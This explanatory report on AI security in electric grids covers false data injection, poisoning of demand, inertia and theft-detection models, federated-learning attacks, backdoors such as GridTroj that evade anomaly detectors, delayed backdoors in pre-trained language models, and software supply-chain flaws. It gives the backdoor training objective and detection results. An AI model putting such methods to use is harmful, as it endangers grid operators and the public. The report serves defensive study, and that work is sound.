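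The operator can also make the attacker's knowledge out of date by changing the grid, for example with devices that alter a line's impedance on command. Suppose the operator does this in the example and the third meter should now show 3x. False data consistent with the new model would add 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, but an attacker with the old model still adds 0.4 to the third reading. That has the same effect on the residual as a single faulty meter reading 0.2 too low. If the true readings are 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, J rises from 3.6 to 10.9, well above the threshold of 6.0. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on AI agents in local grids, cites an earlier proposal of this kind, called topology perturbation. However, altering a line's impedance also redirects power, and the method works only until the attacker learns the new values.

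### How wrong data gets into a model

Utilities archive the readings they receive, so false readings can keep causing problems after the readings return to normal. If a forecasting model retrains every month on the archive, false readings from a single afternoon become training examples. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, includes continuous or periodic retraining on operational data in its standard description of an AI system.

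Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality of Neural Power System Optimizers*, distinguish evasion attacks, which change a model's live input, from poisoning, which alters its internal weights. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review by some of the same researchers, found some overlap in the literature between the terms "data poisoning" and "false data injection".

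Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit the records, so an error in the records has the same effect whether an intruder introduced it or a technician caused it by entering the wrong scaling factor for a meter. Suppose a town uses 1,000 megawatts on a typical winter evening, and a simple model forecasts the average of past evenings. If a fifth of the records are 30% too high, the forecast becomes 1,060 megawatts, and the utility schedules 60 megawatts more than the town needs.

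**Archived measurements** are open to many such mistakes. If a crew replaces an instrument transformer and nobody updates the ratio that converts its signal to amperes, every later reading will be wrong by the same proportion. A clock change can shift a year of hourly records by one hour. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a zero that means "sensor offline". An intruder who can write to the historian could create any of these errors, and might prefer them because they would look like ordinary carelessness.

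**Fault labels** record the cause of each disturbance in a model's training data. People usually supply them, often from a crew's notes. If crews write "tree contact" whenever they find no obvious cause, the model will learn to attribute equipment failures to trees. Occasional random mistakes are less serious. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) tested the effect of randomly mislabelling 5%, 10% and 20% of the training examples for models that recognise handwritten digits. With 20% wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. The accuracy of a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%. Handwritten digits are very different from grid faults, so the exact figures may not apply, but the experiment shows that some models can remain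 accurate when many training labels are randomly wrong.

**Technicians' feedback** is another kind of label. A model that warns of failing transformers may learn from whether staff confirm or dismiss its warnings. If busy staff dismiss a hundred warnings at once to clear the screen, the model learns to treat the conditions behind them as harmless. A disgruntled employee could deliberately cause the same error. The labels can also be biased if crews inspect only the transformers that the model flags and the utility records the others as healthy without checking them.

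**Simulated data** fills gaps where real examples are scarce, such as rare equipment failures. Its errors can be very uniform, because one incorrect line rating in the simulator affects every example that involves that line. Agah and colleagues note that most of the models researchers have built for fast generator scheduling learn from a single simulation package, MATPOWER. The researchers then transfer its results into other software for training, which gives an intruder a chance to alter them.

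**Outside weather feeds** are beyond a utility's control, yet demand forecasts depend heavily on them. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen and Tan (2019) falsified only the temperatures from online weather services and could push load forecasts in whatever direction they chose, without knowing the forecasting model or the grid. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting* (2025) considers the same risk in the hours after a blackout, when the plan for reconnecting customers depends on how much power they are likely to draw. Both studies altered live inputs, but if a utility also stores the feed and later trains on it, the false temperatures become poisoned data.

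An attacker can alter data only so much before the changes become obvious. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) tested attacks of different strengths on a model that forecasts electricity prices. Above a strength of 0.1 on the study's scale, the altered inputs differed so much from the originals that a person could identify them fairly easily. These attacks were again on live inputs, but large changes to archived records should be similarly conspicuous if someone looks at them.

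### Forecasts that are wrong in the expensive direction

An early study of poisoning in a grid model, from 2022, examined inertia forecasts. Inertia comes from the heavy spinning parts of conventional generators, which store energy that slows the change in frequency when a power station suddenly disconnects. Wind and solar plants connected through inverters generally don't provide it in the same way, so operators increasingly need to know how much they will have. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, has used machine learning to forecast inertia in Scotland from demand, the generators expected to be running, and wind and solar output. Heylen, Teng and Browell explain that the cost of operators' precautions and the security they provide both depend on how accurate such forecasts are.

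*Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) describes how the 2022 study worked. The researchers altered some of the training inputs, including power data and data from online feeds, but left the correct answers unchanged. They chose the alterations by solving one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem was to train the model as usual on the altered data, and the outer problem was to find alterations that would make the grid as expensive as possible to run while keeping the forecasting error small.

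The design exploits the fact that forecast errors of the same size can differ in cost. *Evaluation of the impact of inertia on system operation cost* found that forecasting too high and forecasting too low raise operating costs by different amounts. A model whose errors all fall on the more expensive side can therefore cost much more than one with the same average error whose errors are scattered evenly around the truth. A utility that judges models only by average error would rate the two equally.

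In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) found further evidence for this in an experiment on backdoors in forecasts of DER output. Their method produced forecasts closer to its intended false pattern than an earlier attack did. It also disrupted grid operations more, because they had chosen the pattern for its effect on operations. They describe an earlier cost-oriented method that poisoned a random half of the training samples, and argue that such a large share is hard to hide. An attacker with enough access to change half of a utility's archive probably also has simpler ways to do harm.

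Attackers can skew demand forecasts more crudely by altering records of past demand. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) fitted a standard regression model to such records and simulated attackers who raised some of the values. Models fitted to the altered data tend to overestimate demand, which wastes money. Lowering the values would be more dangerous for supply, since the utility would schedule too little generation. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review, reports that widely used demand models stop producing reliable forecasts when the corruption is large.

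Statistical methods that give less weight to extreme values can help. In the winter evening example, the median would still be 1,000 megawatts with a fifth of the records wrong, even though the average is 1,060. These methods work only while most records are sound. If the wrong scaling factor applied to every evening, the median would be wrong too.

### Poisoned generator schedules

Agah and colleagues tested models with more direct influence on the grid. Operators often need to recalculate the cheapest workable output for each generator every 15 minutes, a problem called optimal power flow. Neural networks can learn to approximate the answer much faster than conventional solvers. The researchers trained three such models on 200 simulated examples from a 200-bus test grid. They then altered the demand figures in the training data, by up to 75% each, to make the models recommend more generation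 than necessary.

| Model | How it handles grid limits | Cost error, clean | Cost error, poisoned | Distance outside limits, clean | Distance outside limits, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty method | Discourages violations during training | 11% | 220% | 0.06 | 30.0 |
| DC3 | Corrects the answer in a series of steps | 2% | 277% | 0.10 | 33.3 |
| LOOP-LC | Forces every answer within the limits | 4% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

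The cost error is the average gap from the best possible schedule, as a share of that schedule's cost. The last two columns give the average distance from the nearest schedule that the grid could carry out. DC3 was the most accurate model on clean data but had the largest errors after poisoning, so accuracy on clean data did not predict robustness. LOOP-LC stayed within the limits because its structure prevents violations, but its cost error still nearly tripled.

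These results probably overstate the danger to a working utility. The attacker knew the dataset and had a rough idea of each network's structure, and 200 examples is very few. Agah and colleagues argue that a 75% change would be hard to notice because most of the values were small, but a utility could compare the training data with its own meter records. Almost any test against a conventional solver would also reveal errors of over 200%. Two of the three researchers had helped develop LOOP-LC, so an independent comparison is needed. It is still plausible that enforcing limits in the model's structure helps, because this doesn't depend on the training data being right.

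### Electricity theft and shared training

Poisoning is harder to notice when a model is trained to detect something rare, such as electricity theft in smart-meter data. In a dataset from the State Grid Corporation of China, thieves make up about 9% of customers, according to *Towards Secure and Scalable Energy Theft Detection* (2026). A model that labels every customer honest would be right 91% of the time. If poisoned data caused a good model to miss a third of the thieves, its overall accuracy would fall by only about three percentage points. The review *Data Poisoning* cites studies in which poisoned meter data deceived theft detectors. A utility would learn more from the share of known thieves its model catches than from overall accuracy.

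Some researchers want to train these models without collecting customers' data in one place. In federated learning, each home or meter trains its own copy of a model and sends only the resulting weights to a server, which averages them and returns the average to everyone. This protects privacy, but it also prevents the utility from inspecting the training data, and a bad contribution from one home affects the model every home receives.

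*Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (Telila, Senevirathne and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of altered training data, using three years of hourly readings from 19 homes in London, Ontario. The models had to tell normal days from days with unusual consumption. The main experiment simulated attacks from nine of the homes by altering 30% of their training data. One model, a neural network designed for sequences, was 91.6% accurate when trained on clean data. Adding random noise reduced this only to 90.1%. Swapping the labels "normal" and "abnormal" reduced it to 40.7%, and changes calculated to mislead the model as much as possible reduced it to 23.5%.

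The most useful result for defenders is that calculated changes do more damage than random noise. Scattered sensor errors largely cancel out in training, but errors that push the model in one direction accumulate. Accidental errors are therefore most dangerous when they are systematic, such as a wrong scaling factor or consistent mislabelling of faults. Deliberate errors can do even more harm because the attacker chooses which way they push the model.

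A few malicious homes making calculated changes were enough to reduce accuracy, to 72.5% when a tenth of the homes were malicious and 49.2% when a fifth were. Telila and colleagues conclude that federated training is more vulnerable than central training. The final accuracies were similar, with central training falling from 95.7% to 22.4%, but federated training suffered this harm from about half as much bad data. The central experiment altered 30% of all the data, while in the federated one nine of the 19 homes altered 30% of theirs, or about 14% of the total.

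The setting was artificial. The researchers had no real examples of abnormal days, so they treated all the recorded days as normal and created abnormal ones by adding spikes and dips. Accuracy fell most with strong alterations and stayed at around 89% with weak ones. A model that is right 23.5% of the time on a yes-or-no question is much worse than a coin toss, and a utility would be unlikely to put it into service. The utility might notice even a drop from 91.6% to 72.5%, but a skilled attacker could aim for a smaller one.

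The server can try to detect malicious participants from the weights and accuracy figures they send. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AntiFLipper* on a standard set of photographs, with 40% of participants swapping all their labels. Their method identified every attacker without excluding an honest participant, and reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for the best of six alternatives. In another test, there were no attackers but participants' data differed sharply. A simpler version of the accuracy check wrongly excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20 honest participants, while the adjusted version excluded none. The adjusted version may not do as well on meter data, but the same problem is likely to arise there, because homes with solar panels, electric cars or night-shift workers have unusual consumption. A crude filter could exclude these customers, whose data would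 be the most useful for training the model.

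## Compromised models and backdoors

A utility that guards its own data can still receive a compromised model, because other companies often choose the training data, train the model, store the file and send out new versions. Someone could interfere at any of these stages. The hardest interference to notice is a backdoor, which has no effect until its trigger pattern appears in the input.

### How a model can arrive compromised

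A supplier may train a model on poisoned data, which the utility usually has no way to examine. An attacker can also change the model without touching any data, and Kiribuchi and colleagues list this model poisoning separately from data poisoning. A trained model is largely a file of numbers, called weights, which determine how much each input affects the output. Stewart and colleagues describe a maintenance model whose altered weights make it less sensitive to signs of failure such as temperature spikes. For example, a simple model might add 2 points for each degree a transformer is above its normal temperature and 1 point for each unit of vibration, and warn staff at 40 points. A transformer that is 18 degrees too hot and has a vibration reading of 6 scores 42, which triggers a warning. If somebody changes the 2 to a 1, the same transformer scores 24 and staff get no warning. An engineer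 could spot that change by reading the file, but this is little help with a neural network, which can have millions of weights, few of which mean anything on their own.

A pre-trained model can pass a defect on to every model derived from it. Stewart and colleagues explain that builders may adapt only the final layers to the new task, which leaves the earlier layers unchanged. Even if builders adjust every layer (fine-tuning), the utility's own data is unlikely to contain the input that triggers the defect, so nothing in the training would teach the model to stop responding to it.

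In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in forecasting models and tested thirteen existing defences, including fine-tuning on trusted clean data. They measured how far the model's forecasts on triggered inputs were from the output the attacker wanted, so a larger distance is better for the defender. On road-traffic data, fine-tuning raised this distance from 17.8 to 30.9 for a simple backdoor, but only from 14.2 to 18.2 for a more advanced one called BackTime. A utility therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a compromised model on its own data will make it safe.

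An update can also replace a sound model with a compromised one after the utility has finished its tests. Thapa and colleagues count update channels as part of the AI supply chain. In their hypothetical case, either a compromised update or a tampered document could lead the transmission operator's assistant to give the same unsafe advice.

Retraining a model from scratch on clean data should remove poisoned behaviour and altered weights, but it may not be enough if the defect is in another part of the system. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes two backdoors. One survived full retraining because it exploited a flaw in one of the system's components. An attacker can add the other after training, without access to any training or test data. The researchers tested both on models that play Atari video games, so the results may not carry over to grid control.

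### What a backdoor is trained to do

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a forecasting model has two aims, which *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) sets out. On clean input, the model should forecast as well as a normal one. On input that contains the trigger, it should produce a pattern that the attacker has chosen. Training can serve both aims at once by making this total as small as possible:

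L = L_clean + λ L_trigger

L_clean is the model's error on ordinary inputs, L_trigger is the distance between its output on triggered inputs and the output the attacker wants, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of L_trigger relative to L_clean.

The attacker and an honest supplier both try to make L_clean small. A utility checks much the same thing when it compares a model's forecasts with what later happened, so the usual acceptance test measures something the attacker has already optimised.

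A tester who found the trigger by luck might still see nothing wrong. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes backdoors in pre-trained language models that stay dormant until the trigger is present and a separate delay condition is met.

### GridTroj and the cost of a false forecast

The most detailed test of a backdoor in grid operation is Chen and colleagues' experiment on DER forecasts, published in June 2026, which used a method called GridTroj. The experiment concerns local distribution networks, where a program called an optimiser uses forecasts of solar and wind output to search for the best workable plan for the next day. The backdoor is only in the forecasting model, so the optimiser works correctly but bases its plan on a false forecast.

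The researchers tested three control tasks on four IEEE test feeders, standard model networks that engineers use to compare methods. These had 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses. The researchers ran 200 scenarios for each combination of task and feeder. The forecasting model used one to seven days of past data to forecast the next day in 15-minute steps. The optimiser made its plan, and the researchers then applied it to the actual solar and wind output in the dataset.

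Their main measure is the gap between the result and the best possible one:

gap = (C − C\*) / C\*

C is the actual value of the total that the optimiser tries to minimise, and C\* is what the total would have been with a perfect forecast. A gap of 0.10 means the result was 10% worse than the best possible. The researchers also recorded how often voltages went more than 5% above or below their nominal value. The table gives averages over the four feeders.

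| Control task | What the optimiser minimises | Gap, clean model | Gap, triggered backdoor | Voltage violations, clean model | Voltage violations, triggered backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | Power lost in the lines, plus penalties for voltages outside limits | 0.110 | 0.873 | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Economic dispatch | Cost of bought power, battery use, wasted solar power and switching | 0.013 | 0.185 | 0.07% | 0.28% |
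| Combined control | Operating cost, with voltage penalties and electric-vehicle charging | 0.031 | 0.278 | 0.14% | 0.48% |

Even the clean model falls short of the best possible result, because no forecast is perfect. In voltage control, its total was 11% above the best possible, while the total with the backdoor triggered was 87% above. The backdoor therefore made the total about 69% higher than the clean model's (1.873 / 1.110 ≈ 1.69). The same calculation gives about 17% for economic dispatch and 24% for combined control.

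The voltage-control figure is the largest but also the hardest to interpret, because it combines lost power with penalties whose size the researchers chose, so it isn't an amount of money. Violation rates are easier to judge, and in voltage control the backdoor raised them more than sixfold, though they stayed below 1%. Most of the harm in these averages is inefficient operation rather than loss of control. In all three tasks, the gap was smallest on the largest feeder. For voltage control it was 1.232 on the 33-bus feeder and 0.454 on the 123-bus feeder, so the averages may overstate the effect on larger networks.

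Chen and colleagues also calculated "attack efficiency", the increase in the optimiser's total for each unit of change to the forecast. In voltage control, GridTroj averaged 5.2, compared with 2.6 for BackTime and 3.4 for BadTime, two earlier backdoors that don't take the effect on operations into account. The attack was most efficient with PatchTST, the strongest forecasting model they tested, so buying a more accurate model wouldn't protect a utility.

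### How well GridTroj stayed hidden

On clean input, the backdoored model was nearly as accurate as the clean one. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome, was 0.050 on the 33-bus feeder, about 9% higher than the clean model's 0.046. On the 69-bus feeder it was 0.047, about 15% higher than the clean model's 0.041. The researchers could see these differences only because they had a clean model for comparison. A utility that buys one model usually has no clean copy, and would probably attribute a slightly higher error to the weather or the supplier's design.

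They also trained two anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal data looks like and flag anything unusual, on clean data and then applied them to poisoned data. Against GridTroj, the detectors had AUC scores of 0.504 and 0.505. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0.5. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of poisoned examples caught, were both 0.019 out of 1.

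The same detectors did better against BackTime, with AUCs of 0.660 and 0.728, and better still against an older poisoning method, with 0.782 and 0.821. Simple physical checks also helped with the earlier backdoors, which sometimes produced solar output at night or wind power that didn't match the wind speed. GridTroj produced almost no such errors. These checks take little effort and are worth having, but they mainly catch careless attackers.

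The people who designed the attack also chose the detectors, and two general-purpose detectors are a small sample. However, Nguyen and colleagues, who were working on defence, had similar trouble with three other techniques for recognising triggered inputs while a forecasting model is in use. Against BackTime, the AUCs on three datasets ranged from 0.39 to 0.55. This is partly because a backdoor may affect only a few of the many data series a model reads, so a test that scores all of them together can miss it.

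### What went wrong in the case study

Chen and colleagues used the combined task on the 33-bus feeder to trace how one attack affected equipment. The triggered model forecast too much solar power, but this did not affect two kinds of voltage equipment. The transformer's tap changer, which raises or lowers voltage in steps, stayed at or near its highest position for most of the day. The capacitor banks, which support voltage, correctly provided more support around noon.

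Because the solar forecast was too high, the optimiser scheduled too little battery charging in advance. The network then ran short of energy and had to buy power when prices were highest. It also cut back or interrupted vehicle charging in the evening, when many drivers wanted to charge quickly.

An operator watching only voltage equipment would have seen nothing unusual in this case. The mistake was in the timing of energy use and became visible only hours after the optimiser produced its plan.

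How serious this would be depends on whether the network can limit vehicle charging in real time. If it can, the result is extra cost and some annoyed drivers. Otherwise, fast charging overloads the network, and Chen and colleagues' software found no plan that kept it within its limits. That indicates a possible security failure, but the study didn't simulate a blackout, because it didn't model how relays and operators would respond. Chen and colleagues say the outcome depends on how a particular utility is set up.

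### Backdoors that hide or misplace faults

A backdoor in a fault detector could do harm more directly, by leaving a dangerous condition in place while staff believe everything is normal. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, May 2026) studies this with a model built to match a snapshot of a network's electrical state to the closest of several written descriptions, such as one of a fault. The data came from a simulation of the 123-bus feeder, and the "faults" were voltages that were too high or too low, not short circuits. The backdoor was meant to make the model label a fault as normal whenever the trigger was present.

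Jean and Kuniyilh conclude that their backdoor attack succeeds even when only 10% of the training data is poisoned, but their evidence for this is fairly weak. On clean data, the backdoored models had an average accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a clean model. That average covers models with 10%, 20% and 30% of the data poisoned, so it doesn't describe the 10% case. They show the attack's results only in charts, and report that it became more successful as the poisoned share rose, so it was least successful at 10%.

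Jean and Kuniyilh show that the backdoored model performs poorly on triggered data, but they don't report how a clean model performs on the same data. If the trigger alters the data enough to cause errors in a clean model too, at least some of the backdoored model's error comes from the altered data and not from the backdoor. Most of their experiments tested only whether the model could detect a fault, so they provide little evidence about how well it can locate one. Even without an attack, the model was wrong in about one in eight cases, which would make a utility reluctant to depend on it.

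An older study, *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (Bai, Wang and Li, 2022), provides stronger evidence. Using 1,642 simulated examples from a 68-bus system, Bai, Wang and Li trained three kinds of model to identify which line had a fault, choosing between 86 fault locations and normal operation. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the models output the attacker's chosen location for more than 98% of inputs containing the trigger, on average. Accuracy on clean data fell by 0.04 and 1.81 percentage points for two neural networks, and by 9.31 points for an older type of classifier. A utility might well notice the 9.31-point drop but not the two smaller ones.

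Bai and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from zero upwards and found that the success rate rose with it, which ties the effect to the poisoning. They designed the false data to obey the power flow equations, stay within equipment limits and agree with state estimation, so that it could pass the usual bad-data test. The main limitation is the small dataset. A fifth of it was used for testing, or about 330 examples, which is fewer than four for each possible answer.

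Attackers can also target defensive software. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) cites a backdoor attack on models that detect false data injection and another on anomaly detectors in industrial control. If a utility relied on a backdoored detector, an attacker could switch off the warning just before sending false measurements.

### How realistic the attacks are

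In the grid studies, the attacker has to get the backdoor into the model and later get the trigger into the live data the model reads. *Beyond Immediate Activation* assumes the attacker has full access to the training dataset but no knowledge of the model's design. Jean and Kuniyilh assume even more access, since their attacker may take part in the training or receive information about the model's errors while it learns.

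An attacker who can already alter live data may not need a backdoor. Chen and colleagues compared the GridTroj backdoor with an attack that changes only the live inputs. In voltage control, the average gap was 0.873 with GridTroj and 0.289 with the live-input attack. The live-input attack used an older type of forecasting model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the backdoor.

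An attacker can get both kinds of access more easily if one company supplies both the model and its live data. Customers and outside vendors run many DER, and Chen and colleagues assume that an independent vendor manages each data stream or forecasting model. A dishonest employee of a vendor that supplies both, or an intruder in its systems, could plant a backdoor and later trigger it. But the GridTroj attacker also has to see the inputs and outputs of the utility's optimiser to work out which false forecast would do the most damage, and a forecasting vendor might not have access to those. An insider or a patient, well-funded intruder is therefore a more plausible attacker than a casual outsider.

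The simulations also leave out some factors that would limit the harm. In GridTroj's tests, the optimiser sets the vehicle-charging plan and the on-off decisions for equipment a day ahead, and they then stay fixed. A human operator who saw solar output fall well below the forecast at noon could start buying power or charging batteries before the evening.

There is less evidence about models that learn to control equipment by trial and error. According to *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), most backdoor experiments on such models use Atari-style games or simplified control tasks in which the attacker controls everything the model observes. On a grid, an attacker would normally control only some of the readings, and the others might contradict the false ones. The study's own attack worked on a small real robot, so such attacks can succeed outside a simulator.

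### Whether this has happened at a utility

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a backdoored or deliberately altered model at a utility. In April, the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced a platform where utilities and suppliers can test attacks on their models. It warned that adversaries can manipulate AI models or extract private information from them, but cited no case of this happening at an energy company.

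The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred. A triggered backdoor would cause a bad forecast or a missed fault, and both also happen for innocent reasons. The security company Vectra AI, in a guide also called *Data Poisoning*, found no figure for how often poisoning happens in any of the surveys it checked. Electrical Review's *If AI is compromised, what fails next in critical energy operations?* reports that only 14% of energy organisations have a response plan specifically for AI incidents.

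The same guide reports that in May 2026, researchers found malware in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The incident did not involve the power industry or a behaviour hidden in a model's weights, but it shows that a tainted model package can become popular before anyone discovers the problem.

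## Vulnerable software libraries and components

A grid device can contain a serious flaw even if nobody has tampered with its data or its AI model. Programmers usually use libraries written by others for common jobs such as encrypting messages or reading files. A flaw in one library can pass through several companies before it reaches a substation.

### From a library to a substation

Suppose the flaw is in a library that checks digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity to each other. A software company includes the library in a protocol stack, the code that lets devices exchange messages under a common standard. A relay manufacturer buys the stack and builds it into the relay's firmware. An integrator, the company that assembles equipment into a working system, installs the relays in a substation next to another manufacturer's gateway computer, which also uses the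 library. The utility that takes over the substation has a contract with the integrator and perhaps with the relay manufacturer, but it may never have heard of the people who maintain the library.

The number of affected products can multiply at each step. If five protocol stacks include the library, four manufacturers use each stack, and each manufacturer builds ten products on it, the flaw could be in 200 products. *Securing the Modern Grid*, an Idaho National Laboratory study (Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2025), reports that battery manufacturers also supply components for solar and wind plants and use shared platforms for them, so one compromise can affect several kinds of plant.

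A well-documented case is Ripple20, a set of 19 flaws that the Israeli security company JSOF published in June 2020. The flaws were in a small networking library from the American company Treck. Nobody had a list of the devices that contained the library, so JSOF had to estimate the number, which it put at hundreds of millions, including industrial controllers and medical equipment. A Japanese company had also sold its own branch of the code under a different name, so a manufacturer that searched its records for "Treck" could have missed the flawed code.

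### The software around an AI model

An AI model adds more components to this chain. Developers train and run models with frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which depend on many smaller packages. An inference server holds a trained model in memory and answers requests from other programs. A gateway package forwards requests to several providers' models, so it often handles the access keys for all of them. Meters and other field devices use smaller programs, called edge runtimes, to run models on less powerful processors.

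In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a Sandia National Laboratories review, Smith and Ingram (2025) argue that an intruder who already has access to a system will often find the software surrounding an AI model easier to attack than the model's mathematics. If they are right, a utility worried about backdoors should worry at least as much about the programs that load and run its models.

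Some file formats can store program instructions alongside a model's weights, and those instructions run as soon as somebody opens the file. Python's pickle format is a widely used example. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that models exploiting the same weakness were still appearing there a year later. The harm occurs before the model makes its first forecast, so a test of its accuracy would come too late to prevent it.

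The Keras library introduced a safe loading mode for one kind of embedded code, but Smith and Ingram explain that the library may still use its older, vulnerable code for a file in an older format, so even a fully updated library can be unsafe. They recommend testing models in an isolated environment, turning on safe loading, and checking digital signatures. A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since the supplier signed it, but the supplier may have signed a file that was already compromised.

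Edge runtimes often run compressed models. To fit a model onto a small processor, engineers store its weights less precisely, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Smith and Ingram cite studies in which attackers designed a model to misbehave only after this compression. A utility should therefore test the compressed version that its devices will run, because the original may behave normally.

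Inference servers and gateways mostly have more ordinary weaknesses. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a security laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes model servers that small teams install without a password. An outsider who reaches one may be able to use its computing power or copy or tamper with the model. An attacker who compromises a popular gateway package can put malicious code in the path of every request. An intruder would usually still have to get from the business network into OT before affecting the grid.

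Attackers can also publish a malicious package and wait for developers to install it. In late 2022, someone uploaded a package to Python's main public index under the same name as a component of a test version of PyTorch. The standard installer gave priority to the public index, so it installed the malicious package, which collected usernames and files from the computers it reached. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*, a September 2025 alert from CISA, describes a self-replicating worm that had compromised more than 500 packages in npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code. The worm searched for developers' access keys and used them to spread to other packages. Neither attack was aimed at power companies, but their suppliers use the same public collections.

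### Why flaws remain for years

Grid equipment lasts much longer than most software companies support their products. Substations and control centres routinely run programs that are years or decades old, according to Power Magazine's *Project Glasswing*. The manufacturer may have stopped issuing updates or gone out of business, as some inverter makers did after the Blue Cut fire. The utility then can't get a fix, even if the maintainers of the vulnerable library published one long ago.

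When an update exists, installing it may mean taking equipment out of service. Power Magazine lists planned outages, coordination with the vendor and regulatory approval as common requirements. The manufacturer first has to confirm that the new library works with the rest of the firmware, because a faulty update to a relay could cause the kind of failure the relay is meant to prevent. A utility that installs an unapproved fix might also lose the manufacturer's support.

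Hidden dependencies cause delay before work on a fix begins. The Department of Energy's *CESER Secures Critical Infrastructure Through Cyber Supply Chain Risk Management* (2026) warns that organisations often can't see the indirect dependencies in their digital components, and that having several tiers of suppliers makes it harder to coordinate a response. A relay manufacturer may not know that its product needs a fix until the company that sold it the protocol stack has examined the stack's code.

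In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that serious flaws found by its model Claude Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. This figure covers only the first stage of patching, the maintainers' own fix. It probably also leaves out the slowest cases, since maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

Comparable measurements for installed grid equipment are hard to find. Power Magazine puts the gap between discovery and installation at "months or years" but gives no data. A rough calculation shows that the later stages add most of the delay. Suppose maintainers fix a library in 14 days, a relay manufacturer then needs 90 days to update and test its firmware, and the substation has one suitable outage a year. If the update is equally likely to be ready at any time of year, it will wait about 182 days for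 an outage on average, so the relay gets the fix after about 286 days. Even with an instant library fix, it would take about 272 days. The 90 days and the yearly outage are assumptions, but similar figures would lead to the same conclusion.

### Matching lists of components with known flaws

A utility can look for known flaws in its devices by checking their components against a public catalogue such as CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), whose records usually specify the versions that a flaw affects. The manufacturer produces a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the name and version of each component in the firmware, and the utility or a contractor compares every entry with the catalogue. For example, version 2.3 of a library matches a record of a flaw that affects versions 2.0 to 2.4. Somebody then has to determine whether the device uses the faulty part of the library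 and whether an attacker could reach it.

The American utility Southern Company tried to collect software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list software components, for 38 devices from 17 vendors at a single substation. 60% of the vendors couldn't provide them, according to NASEO's *Energy Cyber Sense (ECS)*, a set of slides on the Energy Department's work. Getting the lists took 60 days and dozens of meetings, and several were out of date. The lists matched hundreds or thousands of known vulnerabilities, but only a handful were exploitable.

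The many irrelevant matches are a serious problem. If 1,000 matches include five exploitable flaws, staff who check them in random order have to examine about 200 for each one that matters. A manufacturer can reduce the work by stating publicly that a particular flaw doesn't affect its product, but the utility then has to trust the manufacturer's analysis. False matches also occur when a manufacturer fixes a flaw in an old version of a library without changing the version number.

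SBOM matching also can't find a flaw that nobody has reported, or one in a component that the manufacturer left off the list. It may fail if a component has two names, as the Treck library did. Even so, a utility with accurate SBOMs could find out in an afternoon which of its devices contain a library with a newly reported flaw, which might otherwise take months.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends a software bill of materials to cover models and datasets. A useful one would name the model and its version, the pre-trained model it came from, its training data, and the framework and runtime it needs. If researchers found a backdoor in a widely used pre-trained model, utilities could look up which products were based on it.

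However, there is much less vulnerability data to check an AIBOM against. Yang and colleagues explain that established databases lack entries for many AI components because the software is so new. Version labels are also inconsistent. Some projects use build numbers or development labels, and others call their newest release "latest", which can refer to different software at different times. A matching tool designed for ordinary version numbers may raise false alarms or miss a vulnerable component. Yang and colleagues built a scanner with more than 1,400 vulnerability rules for over 75 AI components to address these problems, so they have an interest in stressing the weaknesses of existing tools, but their examples are easy to check.

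An AIBOM also gives little information about how a model behaves. The name of a dataset doesn't show whether its labels were right, and two models with the same design can behave differently because their weights differ. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can change it and make the list outdated without any change at the utility. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* makes a similar point about CIP-010, the NERC standard under which utilities record the software on important systems and track changes to it. A vendor can change how a tool behaves by updating its model, without altering anything in that record.

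### Examining firmware and testing equipment

When a manufacturer can't supply a list of a device's software components, analysts can try to identify them from its firmware. They unpack the firmware file into separate programs and search these for version labels, distinctive text and patterns of machine instructions that match known libraries. They can then check the results against a catalogue of flaws, as they would with an SBOM. For a more thorough analysis, they translate the machine instructions back into something closer to source code and look for mistakes that no catalogue contains.

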